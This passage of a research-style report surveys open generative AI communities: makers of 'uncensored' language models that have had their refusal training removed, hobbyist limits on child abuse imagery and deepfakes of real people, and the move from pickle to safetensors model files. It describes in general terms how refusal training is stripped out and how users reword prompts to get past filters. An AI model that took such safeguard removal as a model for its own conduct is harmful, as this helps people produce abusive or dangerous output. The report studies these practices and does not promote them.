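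Lin and colleagues reached a very different result. Two security professionals reviewed GitHub projects by hand and identified 229 applications that used uncensored models. They judged most of them benign and only 14, or 6 percent, malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling. Of the 52 web services the researchers examined, 43 offered something they considered malicious, but they had found those services by searching directories for uncensored and sexual chatbots, so a high proportion was to be expected. The share of "malicious" uses evidently depends on where researchers look and whether they count erotica as malicious.

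All these figures count programs, not how much people use them. The applications on 10a Labs' list had an average of about seven stars each, so many may have no users other than their developers.

### The makers' reasons

Downloads and uploads do not measure attitudes. Hugging Face's public download figures can count the same person more than once, for example when someone rents a new cloud computer and downloads a model again. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used internal records, from which Hugging Face had removed duplicates, because the public figures are less precise. Even an exact count of users would not show why they downloaded an uncensored model. A user may be fed up with over-refusal, planning a fraud or, like Sokhansanj, testing the model for a research paper.

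The makers' own explanations are more informative, although the makers have an obvious interest in sounding respectable. The best known is *Uncensored Models*, a May 2023 essay by Eric Hartford, who later created the Dolphin models. Hartford concedes that OpenAI's safety training is "actually pretty good" for general purposes and that public chatbots should resist dangerous questions, but he argues that people should have other options.

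Hartford defends user control by writing, "It's my computer, it should do what I want," and comparing a model to a toaster, a car and a knife. This is a good reason to let people ask private questions that affect nobody else, but a weaker one when the answer helps someone harm another person. It doesn't apply to services that run on a company's computers, where many uncensored models end up. Most of the 52 web services in Lin and colleagues' study charged for access. The company Venice.ai commissioned a Dolphin model from Hartford that reportedly refuses only 2.2 percent of requests. Hartford could reply that Venice's customers knowingly choose an unrestricted service, but his essay accepted refusals on easily accessible public services.

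**Differing cultures.** Hartford thought that many open models had picked up a liberal American outlook because their makers trained them on ChatGPT's answers. He argued that "every demographic and interest group deserves their model," including Republicans, Democrats, Christians and Muslims. r1-1776, a Chinese model with the Chinese censorship removed, supports his point, since people outside China had good reason to want it. It was the second most liked model on Lin and colleagues' list.

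Hartford planned to start with a model that had no built-in values and let each group add its own, so removing refusals was only the first step toward a Christian or a Muslim model. The page for *WizardLM 30B Uncensored*, a copy of one of his models on another account, repeats this intention. There is little evidence that many people took the second step. Lin and colleagues sorted models by their advertised functions and list none made for particular faiths or political views, though they were looking for harmful functions and may have missed such models. A reader of Hartford's essay doubted that anyone could remove bias from a model, asking, "Wouldn't you just give it another (your) bias in some other direction?"

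**Fiction.** Hartford points out that novels contain murderers and torturers, and that many models refuse to write about them. He also defends erotic role-play as a legitimate and legal use. One reader dismissed his other arguments with "we know you just wanna erp" (erotic role-play). Hartford had been open about this use, listing "sexy stories and the lulz" among the reasons for having such models.

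The evidence of use supports this reason better than any other. Lin and colleagues found 3,446 models advertised for sexual role-play, more than for any other specific purpose, and 37 of the 52 web services offered it. Most of this may be legal fiction for adults, but some is not. Muah.AI, a role-play service with more than 14,000 active users that uses Dolphin models, had to remove prompts involving child sexual abuse, and some users then looked for ways around its rules.

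**Research and curiosity.** Hartford argues that wanting to know how to build a bomb is very different from building one, and that "Intellectual curiosity is not illegal". He is probably right about most people who ask. But refusals are meant for the few who would act on the answer, and a model can't easily distinguish them from the curious. Counting repositories can't separate the two groups either.

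Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the automated tool, made a similar case to Stokel-Walker, saying that removing refusals only "turns a model into an answering machine". (Weidmann has since died, according to NEWSru.co.il's *В Индии найден мертвым создатель инструмента для снятия ограничений с моделей ИИ* (2026).) Andrew Arditi, whose research on why models refuse gave such tools their scientific basis, was less sure, and told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn".

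Companies cite security work as a reason to remove safety training more often than hobbyists do. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes Abliteration, a Palo Alto start-up that advertises AI that "doesn't say no". Its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, offers the product to researchers, government contractors, trust and safety teams, and red teams, who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The 257 cybersecurity programs in 10a Labs' collection suggest that there is real demand for such tools.

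Criminals want the same abilities. On three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings that mentioned uncensored models, including advertisements for criminal services and instructions for building one. The number is small, but criminals have little reason to advertise what they use themselves. Stokel-Walker found a model on Hugging Face whose makers claimed to have tested its ability to produce ransomware. A security tester or an extortionist might use that ability, and either could download the model.

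Abliteration also sells a "policy gateway" that lets business customers set their own rules for the model and keep records of its use. The company built its brand on removing refusals, but it evidently expects some buyers to want limits they choose themselves.

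## Which limits do communities enforce on themselves?

People who remove a company's safeguards may still keep some limits of their own. Two limits come up repeatedly among people who make and share image models. They prohibit sexual images of children and images of real people, especially sexual ones, made without their consent. Most creators endorse both limits in interviews, but their communities enforce the first far more consistently.

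### What creators say

Kang, Lin and Hwang's interviews with 19 people in the United States are the best source on how hobbyists see these limits. Each interview lasted 75 to 90 minutes. All the participants had fine-tuned existing models to make images of things such as anime characters, Afro hairstyles or 1980s fashion, and had shared the results on Civitai, Hugging Face, GitHub or Discord. Fifteen were men, and all but two had other full-time jobs.

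When Kang and colleagues tried out their interview questions, they noticed that people tended to give answers that made them look good. In the main study, they therefore first mentioned common public worries about open models, then asked whether and how such problems had come up in the participant's own work. They also let participants say what "misuse" meant to them before offering examples. These changes probably made it easier to admit to small lapses, but people who make abusive models are still unlikely to volunteer for such a study.

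All 19 participants agreed that models for generating child sexual abuse images, or realistic pictures of identifiable people, could do harm once released. Twelve wanted platforms to take firm action. One woman had found harmful models while combining other people's work. She now tested models before using them because she worried that her users would come across the same material.

The other seven also wanted to prevent explicit harm but had reservations about strict rules. They couldn't be sure their models were safe, because they had built them on other people's models and couldn't track them after release. "I can't control how every user plays it," said one creator, who accepted responsibility for building a model safely but not for its use. Another found pornographic images that people had made with his model against his wishes. The face-swapping developers also disclaimed responsibility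 for users, but these creators had the added problem that the models they started from might already have had harmful abilities.

One participant makes memes for football fans and trains his models on photographs of players. He supported restrictions to protect minors and pointed out that without safeguards "platforms could even get sued." A rule against sexual images of children would not have affected his hobby. But he thought a ban on models of real people, which would have ended it, would be unfair to creators like him and would restrict their creativity.

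Another participant said that "ethics are boring" when explaining why creators keep making sexually offensive models. He attributed this to audiences who want such images and creators who want attention. The remark is therefore better evidence of what he thought the market rewarded than of his own morals.

The wish for attention also affected how participants saw safety tools. Kang and colleagues showed them a form for disclosing a model's sources and a visible mark linking each picture to the model behind it, both meant to tell viewers where a picture came from. Some participants wanted them mainly as a brand, and one expected the mark to "increase my discoverability". Others hoped to use them to set terms for users and protect themselves from blame. Creators might adopt a tool more readily if it advertises their work, but they would then have a reason to leave out unflattering details,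 such as where they got their training pictures. Many had collected artwork from the internet without checking its licence.

Seventeen of the 19 participants relied heavily on a community, usually a Discord server, for advice and feedback. Several put their community's rules ahead of the platforms' written policies, which they found vague. The community rules mostly protected members from each other. For example, they required people to credit other creators, and a member who copied someone's model could be thrown out. One participant said being flagged by the community was a risk "that nobody is ready to take".

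The communities could evidently enforce rules they cared about. But one participant said they did not strictly enforce rules against models for explicit harms unless those harms affected members directly. He was describing only his own circle, but his account fits what others said about their rules. Four participants also worried that relying on a community could make creators neglect their own responsibility to people outside it.

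### A volunteer network's only strict filter

The AI Horde community enforced a limit for the sake of outsiders. Its volunteers lend their computers to strangers, who send in prompts and get pictures back. Its founder, Db0, explains in *AI-powered anti-CSAM filter for Stable Diffusion* that from the beginning, the network's one rule without exceptions was that nobody could use it to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Db0 was unsure whether making such images for personal use was illegal, but "erred on the safe side".

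The first safeguards checked prompts. An earlier post, *NSFW filter is back*, announced that the network would log suspicious requests and flag the accounts and IP addresses behind them, partly to deter people. Some users still kept rewording their requests. Db0 called the problem "a losing game" after spending weeks on it.

The new filter also checked the finished picture. It used CLIP, the model behind Stable Diffusion's original filter, to look separately for signs of a child and signs of sexual content, and blocked the picture only if it found both. "You're allowed to draw children, and you're allowed to draw porn," Db0 wrote. The original filter had blocked sexual pictures of adults even when they were legal.

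Db0 reduced false alarms in two ways. When a legitimate kind of adult picture repeatedly triggered the filter, Db0 adjusted the filter to recognise that subject and make allowance for it. The filter also gave the prompt only a little weight, so a suspicious word could tip a borderline case but could not block an innocent picture by itself. Db0 reported very few false alarms in tests, mostly in anime, where adult women often look young, but gave no error rate. The filter was meant to frustrate abusers until they left, since no filter could catch everything. AI Horde also released its safety code as *horde-safety*, a package other programmers can install.

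Reactions in the comments were mixed. One commenter wrote several long attacks on what they called "mindless, idiotic moralism". They argued that a generated picture harms no child and might give abusers a substitute for real material, and that banning "just one thing" always leads to more bans. They wanted each volunteer to decide whether to use the filter. Db0 replied that volunteers did not want to make such images and could get into serious trouble if someone found them on their machines. Anyone who disagreed could run an uncensored copy of the software, which was free.

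Both this answer and the face-swapping leaders' refusal to help people make pornography are compatible with Freedom 0. The commenter said that "all statistics" supported the substitution argument but cited none, and ignored the possibility that a generated picture could resemble a real child. Their point about the law was stronger, because the filter also covered drawings that nobody could mistake for photographs, so fear of prosecution may not have been the only reason for the filter.

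Another commenter defended the filter, saying it was meant to keep the network from producing illegal images, not to police what people did at home. Someone else asked whether it was wasteful to run a second model on every picture. One volunteer complained that the filter had flagged one of his several dozen pictures, though he said he only ever asked for pictures of mature women. He disliked the idea of a log connecting his username with child abuse, and was considering withdrawing his computer from the network. A false alarm from this filter is worse than an ordinary black square because it implies an accusation.

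Db0 also told the critic that the Horde had "almost no filters, except for this one". The post describes no similar safeguard against sexual pictures of real adults.

### Models of real people

Civitai already had written rules on depicting real people and minors before May 2025, when it banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the ban was partly a response to new laws and pressure from payment companies. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) compared the earlier rules with what was on the site. Civitai prohibited photorealistic depictions of minors, and the study found no models designed to make them. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and was removing another five to ten models a month.

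Civitai's rule on real people had a large gap. It forbade users to show them "in any mature or suggestive context" and said that everyone had a right to their own likeness. But this applied to pictures on the site, and the policy did not explicitly forbid models that imitated someone without consent. A creator could advertise a model of an actress with non-sexual sample pictures, and anyone who downloaded it could use it to make pornography of her off the site.

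Hawkins and colleagues collected data on every Civitai model whose creator had tagged it "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, with almost 15 million downloads. Some depicted people who were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The models were uploaded by 2,804 accounts. About half had uploaded only one, while a single account had uploaded 975.

Researchers read the names and descriptions of 15,349 fairly popular versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 were meant to imitate a real person, and 96 percent of those depicted women. None of the descriptions they examined mentioned the person's consent. Hugging Face's policy explicitly required consent, yet the site hosted nearly 200 of these models, about 4 percent of the models they examined there, compared with 18 percent on Civitai. The stricter rule may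 have helped, but Civitai also catered much more to people who make pictures for fun, so the two sites probably attracted different creators.

For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any images, so they could not tell how often people used the models for pornography. Creators had tagged 14.5 percent of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 0.2 percent "nude". Explicit tags would have drawn attention to a breach of the rules, so their rarity is weak evidence of what users made. Some descriptions were more open, and one creator mentioned having trained a model of an adult performer on explicit pictures.

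*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found a similar count using a different label, Civitai's "person of interest" flag. The data covered more than 40 million images and 231,252 models published on the site up to the end of 2024. The flag marked 33,804 LoRAs and similar add-on files, or about 15 percent of the total. Civitai also ranked the most successful makers of celebrity models on a leaderboard, so it rewarded people for making these models while telling them not to use them for anything suggestive.

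The share of images that Civitai rated "not safe for work" rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to 80 percent in December 2024. The category appears to include everything above the mildest of five ratings, and the next level covers images such as those showing revealing clothes, so it is broader than pornography. Automatic classifiers also rate pictures of women as more explicit than they are. Still, a rise this large suggests that the site's culture was changing, and models of real people were circulating among users who increasingly made sexual images.

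Wagner and Cetinic also found a weakness in the limit on depicting children. They examined the 40,000 most downloaded models and read the training captions where the files still contained them. About 5.6 percent of the models with readable captions had tags that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors. Programs whose vocabulary came from an anime site did much of this tagging, so a tag doesn't prove that a creator wanted such pictures. But the tags show that the absence of photorealistic models isn't enough to judge how well the limit works. Wagner and Cetinic praise the AI Horde for using the same kind of tagging program to detect and block abusive images.

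### Requests for particular people

Requests show what people wanted from creators, not just what creators chose to publish. On Civitai, users could offer a "bounty", a reward in the site's virtual currency, to anyone who made what they asked for. For *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. They used a language model to find requests for depictions of real people, then checked each suspected case by hand.

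They confirmed 323, or about 7 percent. Of these, 289 targeted women and 31 targeted men. Only 24 were explicit, judging by the sample pictures and the text of the request. But most bounties on the site asked for a LoRA rather than a finished picture, and someone who receives a LoRA of an actress can use it to make any kind of picture of her.

Civitai put a notice on many bounties for likenesses of real people, saying that it allowed only non-sexual images and non-commercial use. The notice was missing from 14 percent of the non-explicit requests and 42 percent of the explicit ones, where it mattered most, though the latter amounts to only ten bounties. Civitai banned all bounties for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found that requests continued.

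Other users sometimes objected. In one discussion, they questioned the ethics of a request, and the poster replied that the sample pictures showed their wife. Nobody could verify this, and the woman had no way to confirm or deny her consent. The exchange suggests that some members recognised consent as a rule and were willing to raise it in public, but could not enforce it beyond asking.

On 4chan, an anonymous forum, many requests concern people the requester may know. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 3,661 threads from its board for adult requests over 41 days in early 2026. They used software to identify AI-made sexual images and judge whether each one showed a celebrity. Including videos, they had 24,105 items, of which 55.8 percent showed people who were not celebrities. About three-quarters of the 16,876 requests targeted private individuals, and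 22.6 percent of all requests got a matching reply.

These figures are approximate. The celebrity classifier labeled 88 of 100 test pictures correctly, and the researchers counted every video as AI-made pornography after checking 200 and finding that nearly all were. They compare the 55.8 percent with 4.7 percent in earlier research and conclude that abuse has shifted from celebrities to ordinary people. Better tools may well have caused this shift, since they now need only one photograph. But the earlier research included MrDeepFakes, a site that permitted only celebrities, so part of the difference comes from that site's rules.

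The people who fulfilled requests on 4chan had rules too. Cui and colleagues identified 61 active providers, who made about a fifth of the material. Some asked for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester. One ruled out anything "that breaks site rules" and wanted only Asian women from the requester's own life, with no celebrities. Apart from following the site's rules, this provider's conditions were personal preferences. They excluded public figures, whereas MrDeepFakes had excluded private people, so neither rule was based on consent.

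Cui and colleagues attribute this conduct to anonymity and weak moderation, which they say create "a moral vacuum" where people rarely question what they are doing. This interpretation is plausible, but they do not report how often anyone objected. Civitai's users, by contrast, had lasting accounts and could embarrass one another.

### Why is the limit on children stronger?

Criminal law is an obvious explanation. Child abuse images can put the people who host or generate them in legal danger, so Db0 could present the filter as protection for the volunteers. The law on sexual deepfakes of adults is less settled. According to *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026), American law has trouble with such images because they aren't factual claims about what the person did and don't expose private material taken from that person. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) add in *It Takes a Forum*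 that recent laws largely fail to address the people who supply the tools.

The threat of punishment seems to influence hosts more than anonymous users. Medeiros and colleagues studied 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from the second half of 2025. Many members knew about the laws on sexual deepfakes but weren't worried about them. The researchers linked teaching by experienced members to 56.3 percent of the cases in which a newcomer started making images.

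Law can't be the whole explanation, because Db0 banned child abuse images while still unsure whether making them was illegal. Countries' laws differ more on drawn images of minors than on realistic ones, and the tags that Wagner and Cetinic found suggest that Civitai's limit was weaker for drawings. Legal risk could explain that difference, but so could members thinking drawings less wrong, as the Horde's critics did.

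Moral agreement explains communities' limits less well than it first appears to. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of sexual deepfakes on X, summarises a survey that found strong opposition to making and sharing such images without consent, especially when they show sexual acts. All of Kang and colleagues' participants also recognised the harm. But agreement weakens when people consider particular cases, and the survey's answers varied with gender and with the relationship between the person depicted and the maker. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* cites research in which perpetrators described their actions as a joke or as curiosity about the technology. Few people openly make such excuses for sexual images of children, though some do in the Horde's comments.

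Db0's weeks of work and Civitai's 400 blocked uploads show that there is demand for both kinds of image. Almost no members in good standing lose anything when a site bans sexual images of children, but many ordinary members want models of real people for harmless uses such as football memes. Banning those models takes something away from people who have done nothing wrong, and it would have removed some of Civitai's most popular content.

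It is also easier to write a filter for sexual images of children than for sexual images made without an adult's consent. A program can check, imperfectly, whether a picture contains both a child and sexual content, but it can't tell from the picture whether an adult agreed to it. A platform would have to ask for evidence of consent before it hosted a model, as Hawkins and colleagues recommend. That takes more work than running a filter, and the requester who claimed to be writing about his or her own wife shows why a statement alone would not be enough.

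A large forum could easily include victims of nonconsensual intimate images, so members may not be neglecting victims simply because none are present. That explanation would fit the rules that Kang and colleagues heard about, which protected fellow creators. But in a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2.2 percent said that someone had made intimate images of them without consent. Any victims in a forum would have little reason to identify themselves among people who trade such images.

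However, children are at least as absent as actresses and classmates, and the AI Horde protected them anyway, so absence alone can't explain the difference between the two limits. The Horde's volunteers shared the risk because the pictures would have been on their own computers, whereas someone who publishes a LoRA of an actress leaves nearly all of the risk to her.

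## Which protections have developers adopted willingly?

AUTOMATIC removed the nudity filter from one of the most popular image programs, but also added support for safetensors, a safer file format that cannot carry hidden code. Both decisions make sense if developers accept protections that benefit themselves and require little effort. However, licences that forbid harmful uses and model cards that warn about them have also spread widely, and both mainly protect strangers.

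### Files that can attack a computer

Programmers long saved models with pickle, a part of the Python language that can store almost any object in a program. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries them out when someone loads the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that these instructions can call nearly any Python function. Loading a model can therefore run hidden commands that steal passwords or give an attacker control of the computer. Researchers have found malicious pickle files on Hugging Face.

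Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. According to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025), the file starts with a header that lists the name and type of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. It contains no code for Python to run. The drawback is that programmers can't store the model's structure or any custom code in the file, but that hardly matters to someone who already has a program that runs Stable Diffusion.

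Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit the safetensors format. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the firm found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. It found that the software accepted files that another program could read as a different type, and the developers fixed this. The three organisations published the full audit and planned to make safetensors their default format.

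### A rule among people who share models

Image hobbyists adopted the safetensors format within weeks. In *Supporting `*.safetensors` format*, Patry gave a single reason for adding it to AUTOMATIC's interface, saying that the program could load these files "more safely than with PyTorch weights". PyTorch is the library most models rely on, and its ordinary files use pickle. The interface's developer, AUTOMATIC1111, accepted the change in *Merge pull request #4930 from Narsil/allow_to_load_safetensors_file*. *Merge pull request #529 from EyeDeck/main* added similar support to a popular program for running language models at home.

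An anonymous hobbyist published *A guide on safetensors and how to convert .ckpt models to .safetensors* on 29 November 2022, which has about 78,300 views. The author told readers to convert any models they meant to share, but not to bother converting old ones for their own use. The guide ends by telling people to "stop uploading .pt and .ckpt files", the older types, and to "get with the times gramps". This author mocked other hobbyists for not being careful enough, unlike the Stable Diffusion 2.0 users who had mocked a company for being too careful.

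The guide advises developers to convert a model before sharing it, which gives them almost no safety because the protection goes to whoever downloads the model. This complicates the idea that developers were protecting themselves. But most people who upload models also download them, so everyone in the community benefits if everyone follows the rule. The people it protects are also fellow members who can complain about a dangerous file, unlike a woman whose face appears in a deepfake.

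Some developers also valued safetensors for its speed and compatibility. EleutherAI reported that safetensors files loaded around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor. Casey and colleagues quote a developer who thought the point was "not so much in the 'precaution'" as in the speed. In an exchange titled *safetensors*, artificialguybr offered a converted file to a model's publisher. When the publisher asked what it was for, artificialguybr replied that most programs for home users, such as ComfyUI, now used the format by default. The publisher said thanks and accepted the file, and neither mentioned security.

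### Converting the old models

Hugging Face also built a tool that converted PyTorch models to safetensors and sent the new file to the model's owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject. Casey and colleagues examined 1,032 model pages that were older than safetensors and still active in 2024. They found 418 changes that added a safetensors file, and in 95.7 percent of these the owner had accepted a file from the tool. Nearly all the owners (98.7 percent) kept the old file beside the new one, so anyone whose software loads the old file is still at risk.

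The tool had sent requests to 35,094 model pages. Owners had accepted 13.9 percent, and 83.5 percent were still open. Casey and colleagues infer that most developers either don't trust the tool or don't want to use it. That inference is too harsh, because anyone could ask the tool to convert anyone else's public model, and many owners had probably stopped checking their pages. The standard message, Hugging Face's *Adding `safetensors` variant of this model*, also included the line "Feel free to ignore this PR."

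Model owners accepted 30.6 percent of conversion requests in 2024, up from 12.7 percent in 2023. The few owners who discussed a request mostly wanted to be sure that the converted model still worked, and some had received corrupted files.

Pickle files have become much less common among new models. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found them on 44.9 percent of the Hugging Face pages with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 similarly popular pages created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files on 9.3 percent. The first figure covers models of every age, so the difference between the two isn't a one-year fall. The figures suggest that most people who publish a new model now avoid pickle, while old files stay online for years. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM are among those who still use it.

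Much of the switch from pickle to safetensors required no decision from the people publishing models. Hugging Face made safetensors a required part of Transformers, its main library for language models, then made it the default way to save a model, and later removed the unsafe option. Publishers who use the library usually get the safe format even if they have never heard of pickle. When safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, its maintainers described their goal as a safe format "everywhere by default" in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project*.

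### A safer loader that broke old models

PyTorch's maintainers also tried to make the old pickle files less dangerous. In November 2022 they introduced a restricted loader, which carries out an instruction in a file only if it is on a short approved list, and they later made it the default. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* mentioned an intern at ByteDance who had attacked large training runs by hiding code in model files. It also warned that some legitimate files would stop loading unless users switched the protection off.

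Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular model pages that offered only pickle files. On 219 of them (15.4 percent), at least one model needed something outside the approved list. Some library maintainers responded by disabling the restricted loader for all users, which Kellas and colleagues attribute to convenience and user pressure. One example is flair, a text-analysis library. One of its best-known models, which finds names in English sentences, has over a million downloads. Someone who loads that model the recommended way loses the protection without choosing to.

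Those users can still check Hugging Face's automatic scan, which labels suspicious pickle files. But when Qin and colleagues tested PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, it wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. The warning on flair's model was also a false alarm. To establish this, Kellas and colleagues had to read both the model's instructions and the library's source code, which few users will do for every download.

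In the flair case, developers turned off the restricted loader because it blocked harmless files, even though it protected the user's own computer from theft and sabotage. Stable Diffusion's users likewise complained that harmless images were replaced with black squares, so their complaint alone doesn't show that they cared little about the people in the pictures.

### Malicious extensions for ComfyUI

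Users extend ComfyUI with "custom nodes", volunteer-written add-ons that can run code on the user's computer. One of them, ComfyUI_LLMVISION, stole login details. The hackers said the theft was a protest against AI art, which they called "detrimental to the creative industry", according to 404 Media's *Hackers Target AI Users With Malicious Stable Diffusion Tool on GitHub*.

ComfyUI's team, which leaves content filters to volunteers, responded to the malicious add-ons with rules, scanning and bans. In a January update, ComfyUI (2025) announced that its registry of add-ons would phase out three practices:

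- running text as program code, which could let an attacker take over the computer through a shared workflow;
- installing further software while the program is running, which makes it harder to check what an add-on depends on;
- disguising code so that reviewers can't easily read it.

The team would first warn authors, then block new uses of the first practice after one month and all uses after three. It allowed up to six months for software installation. It already scanned add-ons for suspicious code and would now post the alerts in a public channel, where volunteers could help check them. It also planned a way for users to disable a malicious add-on without updating ComfyUI, and wanted to try a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer.

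These rules created work for honest authors, who had to rewrite harmless add-ons. Yet one commenter below the announcement argued that the team was being too lenient. The commenter wanted an immediate ban on every add-on that broke the rules, reasoning that good developers would update quickly to reach users again, and warned that leaving known dangers online for months could be a crime. This was only one reader's opinion, but it contrasts with the complaints about content filters, where users nearly always wanted fewer restrictions.

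The system had its first well-documented test in October 2025. According to ComfyUI's *Upscaler-4K Malicious Node Pack Post Mortem* (2025), someone published two add-ons containing malware between 17 and 19 October. The scanner flagged them on 21 October, a maintainer confirmed the problem that evening, and the team banned them the same day. Users had downloaded them 790 times by then. A reader later commented that one of the banned add-ons still seemed to be available through ComfyUI's own installer, and asked whether their copy was out of date.

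Some users neglect simpler precautions. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* counted more than 1,000 ComfyUI servers that anyone on the internet could reach without logging in. That is probably a small share of all installations, since most run on home computers that outsiders can't reach. Still, the owners of the exposed servers had left them open to theft when a password would have helped protect them.

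### Licences that forbid harmful uses

A behavioural-use licence lets people use, modify and share a model but forbids listed uses. Anyone who passes the model on must pass on the same restrictions. The idea of a Responsible AI License, or RAIL, dates from 2018, and BigScience, an open research collaboration, later wrote one for its multilingual language model BLOOM. It forbade using BLOOM to break the law, spread verifiably false information or predict whether someone would commit a crime. *Stronger Together* (2023), by Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues at Hugging Face, describes these licences as a result of "the community's reaction to potential misuse".

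Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which restrict how a model may be used, spread quickly on Hugging Face. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues counted the site's licences for *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024). RAIL licences covered 209 model pages in September 2022, about 1 percent of those with a licence. By January 2024 they covered 41,700, or 24 percent, second only to the Apache licence. McDuff and some of the co-authors had helped to develop RAIL licences, so they had an interest in presenting the growth as a sign of demand.

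Many of the 41,700 publishers had little choice, because Stable Diffusion came with a behavioural-use licence and people who fine-tuned it had to keep the restrictions. Text-to-image models were the most common type to carry such a licence, and McDuff and colleagues attribute the growth in these licences to a few famous models and their derivatives. A hobbyist who made a hundred versions of Stable Diffusion could add a hundred pages to the count without reading the terms. RAIL licences ranked fourth by downloads.

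McDuff and colleagues also interviewed four experienced researchers and developers who had chosen a behavioural-use licence for a prominent project. They wanted to release their work openly but worried about how people would use it, and ordinary open-source licences did not address that worry. One said that licensing was "not our expertise, and would have required resources that we didn't have". Another avoided altering an existing licence because users would struggle to tell the two versions apart. These four chose their licences deliberately, but their answers don't show what the thousands who inherited such a licence think of it. The study did not interview anyone who had rejected one.

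As written, the licence restrictions protect third parties better than most filters do. McDuff and colleagues sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 types. Almost all the licences prohibit discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Some also forbid imitating a person's appearance or voice without informed consent, which Stable Diffusion's filter never checked for.

The restrictions conflict with Freedom 0. As a result, McDuff and colleagues note, a developer whose software depends on code under the GPL, which the face-swapping project uses, may not be able to use a RAIL licence.

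Enforcement is a greater weakness. McDuff and colleagues counted licence labels but did not measure whether users obeyed the licences, and they report no case of a developer acting against someone who broke a use clause. The lack of enforcement probably helped the licences spread, since it gave ordinary users little reason to fight the restrictions.

Some newer image models have not followed Stable Diffusion in using licences that forbid certain uses. Black Forest Labs chose Apache 2.0 for its smaller FLUX.2 klein models, and the Open Model Initiative favoured permissive licences. The dispute over Stable Diffusion 3's licence was mainly about ownership and control rather than forbidden uses.

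### Model cards with little in them

Model cards met even less resistance, and Pistilli and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had become "a kind of norm". Users can learn from a card what the model does badly and what its makers don't want it used for. The card can't stop anyone from misusing the model, so its value depends on what the publisher writes.

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues collected 2,347 documents for *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024). Most were cards for the 2,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, and the rest came from GitHub projects with at least ten stars. They searched the documents for words related to ethics, grouped those with nearly identical passages and kept one from each group. After removing irrelevant results, they read the remaining 265.

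Only 21 percent of these documents discussed malicious use or misuse. The share among all popular models was probably much lower, because the search had discarded most of the original collection for not mentioning ethics. Offensive or harmful content made up 63 percent of the misuse that developers mentioned, disinformation 18 percent and invasion of privacy 11 percent. Developers usually presented these as a short list.

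The documents were rarely specific. Of those that discussed risks in a model's behaviour, about 75 percent only mentioned them briefly, 19 percent gave examples and 6 percent reported test results. Of the documents with advice for other developers, about a third suggested a concrete step, such as screening the model's inputs. The rest gave advice such as testing the model before use, without explaining how.

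Many developers had copied their text. Twenty-one documents contained the same sentence about research on bias, and the ethics sections of 21 Hugging Face cards still contained the template's "More information needed". These counts leave out some of the copying, because Gao and colleagues had already removed documents that duplicated each other's ethical passages. In another 28 documents, developers disclaimed responsibility for the model's output or misuse, as did some of Tang and colleagues' participants. A disclaimer protects the developer who writes it, so developers can lengthen a model card out of self-interest without making anyone else safer.

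Bark's developers acknowledged that their model, which generates speech and other audio, could be misused, and they released a separate program that recognises its output. Such a detector can help listeners even if a recording's maker wants to deceive them, because it does not rely on the maker to add a label.

### Watermarks and the effort of choosing

Most watermarks depend on the cooperation of the person who makes the picture. InvokeAI's optional watermark was free and invisible, but one of the program's maintainers doubted that people used it much.

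Adoption seems to depend less on whom a protection benefits than on how much effort it requires, including the effort of making a choice. Restrictive licences and model cards spread even though they protected strangers, while flair's maintainers turned off a loader that protected their own users. Several protections spread with little effort from developers. Hugging Face converted old models for their owners, Stable Diffusion's licence passed automatically to its derivatives, and a template supplied much of the text for model cards. InvokeAI's watermark had almost no downside for developers or users but was not popular, perhaps because users had to find it and decide that they wanted it.

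Self-interest may still explain part of the difference. The watermark's stated purpose was to keep generated pictures out of future training data, which gave individual users little reason to switch it on, whereas some creators welcomed a visible mark that would advertise their work. A trial with the watermark on by default would help to separate the two explanations. If most users left it on, the obstacle was probably the effort of switching it on, whereas users who looked for a way to turn it off would be objecting to the watermark itself.

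## What changes when platforms, payment companies and laws apply pressure?

Image hobbyists depend on companies they don't control to host their models, bring visitors through search engines and, when a site charges money, process card payments. Any of these companies can impose a rule that hobbyists dislike, as Google, GitHub and Discord did with the face-swapping project. Some people then stop, some continue elsewhere, and a few may come to agree with the rule. A fall in the number of models on one website could result from any of these responses.

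### Why models are harder to moderate than pictures

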